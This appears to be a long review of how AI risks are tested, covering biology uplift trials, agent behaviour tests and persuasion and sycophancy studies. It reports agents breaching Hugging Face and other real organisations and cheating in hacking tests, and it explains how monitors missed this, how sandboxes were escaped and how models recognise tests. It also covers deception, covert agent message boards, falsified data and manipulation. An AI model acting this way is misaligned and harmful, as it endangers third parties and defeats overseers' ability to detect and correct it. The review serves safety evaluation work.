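| Hong and colleagues: succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Nine people succeeded at the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

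The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data are also compatible with no benefit, and an effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, so a trial that recorded only final success would have missed most of the apparent benefit.

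The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process. AISI reports a more worrying result from its unpublished studies, in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells. Such a link would be hard to interpret, because the people who use a model most may also be the most persistent.

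### Why paper and laboratory disagree

The two studies differed much more in their tasks than in their AI models. Both relied mainly on mid-2025 models from the same three companies, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap between the studies. A written task only requires the right words, while a laboratory task also requires the right materials, steady hands and the ability to see that something is going wrong. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it mostly by doing and find it hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate movements that text can only describe.

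Novices also struggled to get the best results the models could produce. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often outperformed novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

Incorrect advice from the models may also have limited how much they helped novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), reviewed participants' conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If incorrect advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date, though only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more successes.

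Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overstate how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, and that safety claims need checking in physical laboratories. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may already be reducing the need for expertise, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), argue that inexperience is a poor defence in any case, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

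One result from the laboratory trial supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. But that result also suggests that such skills are accessible without AI. The two kinds of study are easier to reconcile if they are read as measuring different abilities. On that reading, AI greatly improves what novices can work out on paper, but in mid-2025 it improved what they could do by hand only a little, if at all. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of such effects, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

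### Measuring uplift instead of harmful text

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that most red-teaming stops too early. It ends once the model produces harmful text, so it doesn't show whether a person could use that text or whether a web search would have served as well. Anthropic's specialists, for example, found occasional errors in Claude Mythos 5's answers that would have ruined a plan if nobody had caught them. A red-teamer who counted those answers as successes would have overestimated the danger.

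Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Vaccaro and colleagues want testers to measure marginal risk. They call their measure harmful capability uplift and define it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

A U of 1 means the model adds nothing. They also recommend testing the AI alone to find out whether the people contribute anything. They measure this with a second ratio, S, which divides the performance of people with AI by the better of people alone and AI alone. In Zhang and colleagues' data, U is about 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test. On a molecular biology test, S is only about 0.5, because the best model scored 49% alone and novices using AI scored 25%. Someone who copied the model's answers would therefore have been more dangerous than the average participant.

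The ratio is least stable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody does, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study, though, one lucky success in the AI group would be enough to produce this result.

They also want stricter statistics, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend that a study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. Researchers who find no significant difference should also test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. With fivefold uplift as the threshold, Hong and colleagues' result is more reassuring than its low statistical power suggests, because their upper limit of 2.62 is well below five.

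Much then depends on whether a fivefold uplift is the right limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Someone who considers a 30% increase in that likelihood unacceptable would need a lower limit and a much larger trial.

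Even a well-designed study has two limitations. First, participants perform a safe task as a substitute for making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the substitute by showing that performance on one safe task predicts performance on other, similar ones. This makes the inference to a weapon more credible, but nobody can test that inference directly. Second, the studies are slow. Active Site's participants started work in June 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, long after the companies had released the models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming. Such predictions would be rough at best, because there are so few laboratory trials to learn from and written scores overstated the effect in the largest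 of them.

### Acting on "could not rule out"

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence exists. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its uplift trials contributed to a stricter safety classification for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A year later, the company wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It treated the model as if it had, and said it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

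The announcement of stronger safeguards therefore doesn't mean that testers detected a dangerous ability. Early models did so badly on written tests that developers could rule out serious help. Current models do too well for that, and the tests cannot establish that the help would be enough for an attack. In that position a developer has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose p is the probability that the model gives serious help, L the expected loss if such a model is released without extra safeguards, r the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

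p × r × L > C

If the safeguards would prevent half of a loss that is 100 times their cost, they are worthwhile once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 2%. A developer could therefore be right to use them even if it thinks the model is very unlikely to be dangerous.

The main argument against waiting for better uplift studies is precautionary. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen its safeguards before wide release. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' demand for better measurement, since a developer can apply safeguards first and relax them if a good study finds little uplift. But precaution also creates problems, mainly for legitimate researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's.

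Anthropic applies the precautionary default less strictly at its next threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace the few experts able to develop new kinds of weapons. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be near this threshold but below it, and said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had treated the same kind of doubt as enough to count the lower threshold as crossed, but did not do so here. It was still cautious in practice, blocking advanced biology research in the public version and planning to give vetted researchers access to the full model.

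Once safeguards are in place, a developer also has less reason to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Anthropic says it may then spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes sense for a company that controls access to its model, but others still need to know how much uplift the model could provide. When an open-weight model, which has no lasting safeguards, reaches the same level of ability, the harm will depend on that uplift.

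## Harmful actions by the model itself, and models that recognise tests

In the biology studies, the danger came from people who might misuse a model, but an AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. It may delete files its user wanted to keep, use a password it finds, or break into a stranger's computer because that looks like the quickest way to finish its task. Testers use behaviour tests to look for such tendencies before release. In 2026, agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, and the investigations that followed give unusually detailed evidence of how people notice or miss this behaviour.

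### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

Testers measure an ability by looking for the conditions in which the model does best, and one clear success proves that the model can do the task. No single set of conditions is enough to measure a tendency. A model that never breaks a rule during easy work may break it often when its task is impossible, and both findings are correct for the scenario tested. The table shows how often two models misbehaved in tests that OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

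| Scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A supervising model has just refused permission for an action | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the way | 64% | 19% |
| The assigned hacking task is extremely hard, and a system outside the task holds an answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
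| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff (serious misbehaviour only) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranges from about 1 in 740 to nearly 2 in 3 across these scenarios. OpenAI designed most of them to provoke misbehaviour, and only the last row resembles a sample of ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to attack outside systems during a hacking test can also fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's instructions and software.

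Even comparisons between models depend on the scenario. Anthropic (2026) gave its models a hacking exercise they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 21%. The second test was an ordinary software task that a model could finish only by probing the limits of its sandbox (the isolated computer it runs on). There, the rates were 59% for Mythos 5 and 56% for Opus 4.6. A tester who ran only the second test would have missed the large difference between the models in the first.

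### Cheating in hacking tests

A model's tendency to cheat affects its ability scores as well as safety. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. In hacking tests, where models were supposed to attack only the target, they searched the internet for solutions, attacked other machines, and probed the testing software for the answer.

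Every model in the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat at least some of the time, although AISI had not prompted any of them to. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI infers that the rate depends largely on how each developer trains its models.

To check a large number of transcripts, AISI had a second AI model read each one in full and label any cheating. Its staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. For the ability scores it publishes, its staff also read transcripts themselves, and to their knowledge no published result came from undetected cheating. They could still have missed kinds of cheating that neither they nor the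 monitor can recognise.

When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often did not appear in their chains of thought either. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any about the action. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

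AISI also describes a test that had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. It published this account on 21 July, four days before agents in another of its tests began to act against people outside AISI.

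### Unsanctioned attacks during an AISI test

AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also contacted other people directly to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and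 used the accounts and materials it had left.

The attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. A human reviewer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on people's vigilance.

AISI's tests measured hacking skill and had no monitor for this kind of behaviour. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had been going on since 25 July. AISI found the rest only afterwards, when it searched all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

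The counts imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity and some agents built on what others had left, so the runs were not independent.

The setup also encouraged the behaviour. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that a model with safety training would not need the instruction. But some agents went outside the intended scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour.

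### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's incident was larger, and the company's staff had several chances to stop it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

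During training runs in May, agents had started leaving files in this service as notes to one another, which created a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. They also found ways to make the service fetch things from the internet. In July they used it to look for ExploitGym's answers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

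| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
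| 5 July | The package service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to the breach on 20 July |

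The victim therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out. OpenAI's tools had detected parts of the behaviour three times before the breach, but the people who saw each part treated it as a local technical problem. More testing would not have fixed the main failure, which was in how people interpreted and escalated what the tools had detected.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' chains of thought, but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But this is a favourable test of the monitors, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight.

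Impossible tasks also contributed to this incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved beforehand. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join in, but some read the board, wrote that the activity was unethical, and left.

### Behaviour that audits before release did not predict

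After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

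The first search missed a January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic's staff found the incident in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

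Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They included milder examples of the same faults, but never a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one, and the 82% and 21% figures given earlier come from it. In the same test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because an automated auditor tries to provoke the models.

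Recreating a known incident does not always reproduce the behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. But when researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encourage cheating, it attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The result supports OpenAI's view that cheating learned in training contributed to the breach.

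A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. During one of the July incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When researchers reran the model many times from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome was mostly luck.

The behaviour can also take longer to appear than a review lasts. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before using the model widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. It argues for relying more on staged release and live monitoring, with tests before release as one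 part of the system.

### Tests that endanger other people

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that by early August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported models hacking into real organisations during standard safety tests. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had reached the public internet in tests run by outsiders, including AISI. The tests revealed behaviour that nobody had planned to look for, but they also caused it by giving a capable agent a very hard task, reduced safeguards and a way out of the test environment.

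Testers turn the safeguards off to see a model's full ability, and they allow internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is adding monitors that can block an agent while it runs. Speaking about such tests in general, Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026) that letting a model loose on the internet can cause damage outside the test.

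Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, argues that models should be tested during training instead of only once they are finished. OpenAI's incident supports this. The message board appeared during training, and OpenAI's staff later reviewed the transcripts and found that complex cheating had increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this cheating. OpenAI also never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so testers who waited for a release would never have examined it. The company has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

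The researcher Lawrence Chan has replied that no box is secure against a much smarter system. If he is right, testing earlier finds problems sooner but does not make the testing itself safe. OpenAI's experience somewhat supports his point. The company had checked its sandbox, but agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Staff rebuilt the package service in the early hours of 6 July, and agents were back on the internet within two days.

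The AISI and Anthropic incidents support Chan's objection less strongly, because no agent had to defeat a well-made barrier to reach the internet. AISI had left the connection open on purpose, and Anthropic's partner had left it open by mistake. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. So for current models, better containment would remove much of the danger, and testing during training would reveal more of it. Chan's objection matters most for later models, because their testers could no longer assume they had thought of every way a model could escape.

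### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

Testers can safely study dangerous behaviour by simulating everything outside the model. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release, giving it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model could not reach any real network, and other language models generated the response to every command.

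Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious contributions to a simulated open-source project and created false identities to deceive the developers. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, or 0.4%.

In a set of runs that AISI selected as more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of the task in its chain of thought every time, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised that the replies were automated.

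In September, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in many scenarios, including a hacking test in which it never attacked the forbidden system. The findings are compatible, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. But someone who had read only OpenAI's tests would not have expected AISI's result, which is a good argument for having outsiders design their own scenarios.

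In the simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. Replacing the real world with a simulation makes a test safer, but it may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

### How testers measure test recognition

The usual way to check whether a model recognises a test is to have a second AI model search its chain of thought for remarks that, for example, the task looks like an evaluation. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6%.

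Models recognise tests less often when the material is real. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations, which involved several models, was 0.76%, so models occasionally mistake real work for a test. To check how realistic the replay was, OpenAI also asked a model to pick the original from each pair of records. It wrongly chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

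All these figures cover only what a model writes down. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than earlier models and can control that reasoning better. A remark about testing also doesn't prove that the model acted differently because it thought it was being tested. OpenAI tries to identify cases where such reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish cause.

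### Why recognition weakens good results more than bad ones

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of real tasks. It recognises a share r of the tests, and it behaves perfectly whenever it does. The rate that testers measure, m, will then be

m = (1 − r) × f

If the model recognises half the tests, its true rate of harmful actions is twice the measured rate, and if it recognises 90%, the true rate is ten times as high. A measured rate of zero might mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised nearly every test. On these assumptions, the measured rate can understate the problem but not overstate it, and testers cannot correct for this because they don't know r, the share of tests the model recognises.

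In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its testing, and it concluded that, because Astra recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI partly checked whether Astra behaved better in replayed coding tasks because it recognised them as tests. Across all the tasks, Astra had 53% fewer cases of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore isn't explained by cases where the models mentioned a test, though silent recognition might still explain it.

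Sometimes recognising a test makes a model behave worse, and a bad result can then overstate the danger. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. A model might do things in a fake world that it would avoid in the real one. Thinking about the grader can have a similar effect. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how a model found it. Many kept attacking for days to satisfy that check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

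The July incidents make this less reassuring. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the transcript with the evidence changed. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

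## Persuasion, emotional dependence and users in crisis

A chatbot can harm someone by talking them into a false belief, taking the place of friends, or responding badly when they are thinking about suicide. These harms depend on how the person reacts, so testers need human participants or a convincing substitute. Some effects also take weeks or months to appear.

Persuasion is the easiest of these harms to test, because one conversation can shift an opinion and researchers can measure the shift right afterward.

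### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers worked at AISI. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue one side, and rated it again. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

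The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The researchers also tried several ways of making the models more persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
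|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each individual made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people had feared it would persuade this way. The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

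Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers had an AI system check 466,769 of them, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

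The August and March versions of GPT-4o had the same name and were thought to be the same size, but the March version was much more persuasive and less accurate. Tests of the August version alone would therefore have been misleading by March. Testing only the leading companies' models would also miss part of the danger, because picking the best of its draft replies made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as the August GPT-4o.

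A shift of ten points is hard to judge without a human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people who could win cash bonuses. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Participants who had talked to a model also gave charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

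The models' advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater. This suggests that the advantage comes from how much information a model can deliver. Participants could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods, because whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

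Each participant needs only a short session, so outside researchers could run the same experiments on a model before its release. Persuasive ability is therefore about as testable as hacking ability, though recruiting thousands of people costs more than running a model on a simulated network.

### Testing for manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate manipulation from other kinds of persuasion. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons they can examine.

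The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. Some then talked to a model instructed to win them over with manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and a control group read one-sided information cards. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side changed sides.

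| Subject | Read cards | Talked to a model with a hidden goal | Talked to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A tester who had studied only investments would have thought the model far more persuasive than the cards, but the difference was much smaller on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made its conversations about health less engaging. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

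The team also counted uses of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing at least one tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A red-teamer's count of manipulative replies therefore doesn't show how many people the model can sway, though it still matters because people have an interest in not being manipulated even when the manipulation fails.

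The count is also less certain than it looks, because a second AI model did the counting. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on borderline ones.

For ethical reasons, the researchers could not let the model do participants real harm, so they invented the funds and supplements, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. The experiment therefore shows that the model can change small decisions, but not whether it could persuade someone to give up their savings.

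### From one conversation to an election

A shift of ten points in an experiment does not mean a shift of ten points at the polls. As a rough guide, the effect of a persuasion campaign on average opinion is

shift = e × d × k

where e is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, d is the effect of one conversation, and k is the share of that effect that remains on election day. Suppose 5% of voters have such a conversation a month before the election, it moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the effect remains. Average opinion then shifts by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The effect on votes may be smaller still, because someone who moves from 70 to 80 on the scale probably votes the same way. And if the other side uses chatbots too, part of the shift cancels out. Participants in the experiments heard a case for only one side.

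The experiments measure d well, and follow-up surveys give some idea of k. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a literature review, describes experiments with voters in three countries in which the effects also partly lasted more than a month. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

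These experiments can't measure e, because the researchers pay everyone to have the conversation. So for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

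Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinions were counted as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and open persuasion shifted it by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that four in ten participants with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income, so its hidden arguments didn't reach them. This happened even though the researchers had picked a subject that comes up easily, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news to the home page when too few were encountering the subject. On subjects such as abortion, the chatbot would have had far fewer chances to make its arguments. In late September 2026, only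 about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

But rarity is only part of the explanation, since even the people the arguments reached moved by just 0.07 standard deviations or so. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument, and hidden-persuasion conversations typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. Weak models don't explain the small effect. The chatbot ran partly on Claude Sonnet 5, and Velez and colleagues note that earlier Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than competitors in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of seven leading models.

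A determined company could do more than this experiment did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. Even a tiny effect could matter in a close election. But participants rated even this restrained version of the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Hidden persuasion also has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so independent testers could ask the same political questions every week and look for changes. They can also check for wrong answers about voting. Neither test needs participants or the developer's cooperation.

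### How OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a short post within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

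OpenAI's standard tests before the release, including tests of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nobody could quantify the experts' unease, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results and user response. It later called this the wrong decision.

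The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. In training, OpenAI had begun to reward the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users did well.

People noticed the problem through ordinary use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT flattered users excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff, who were monitoring early use and feedback, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

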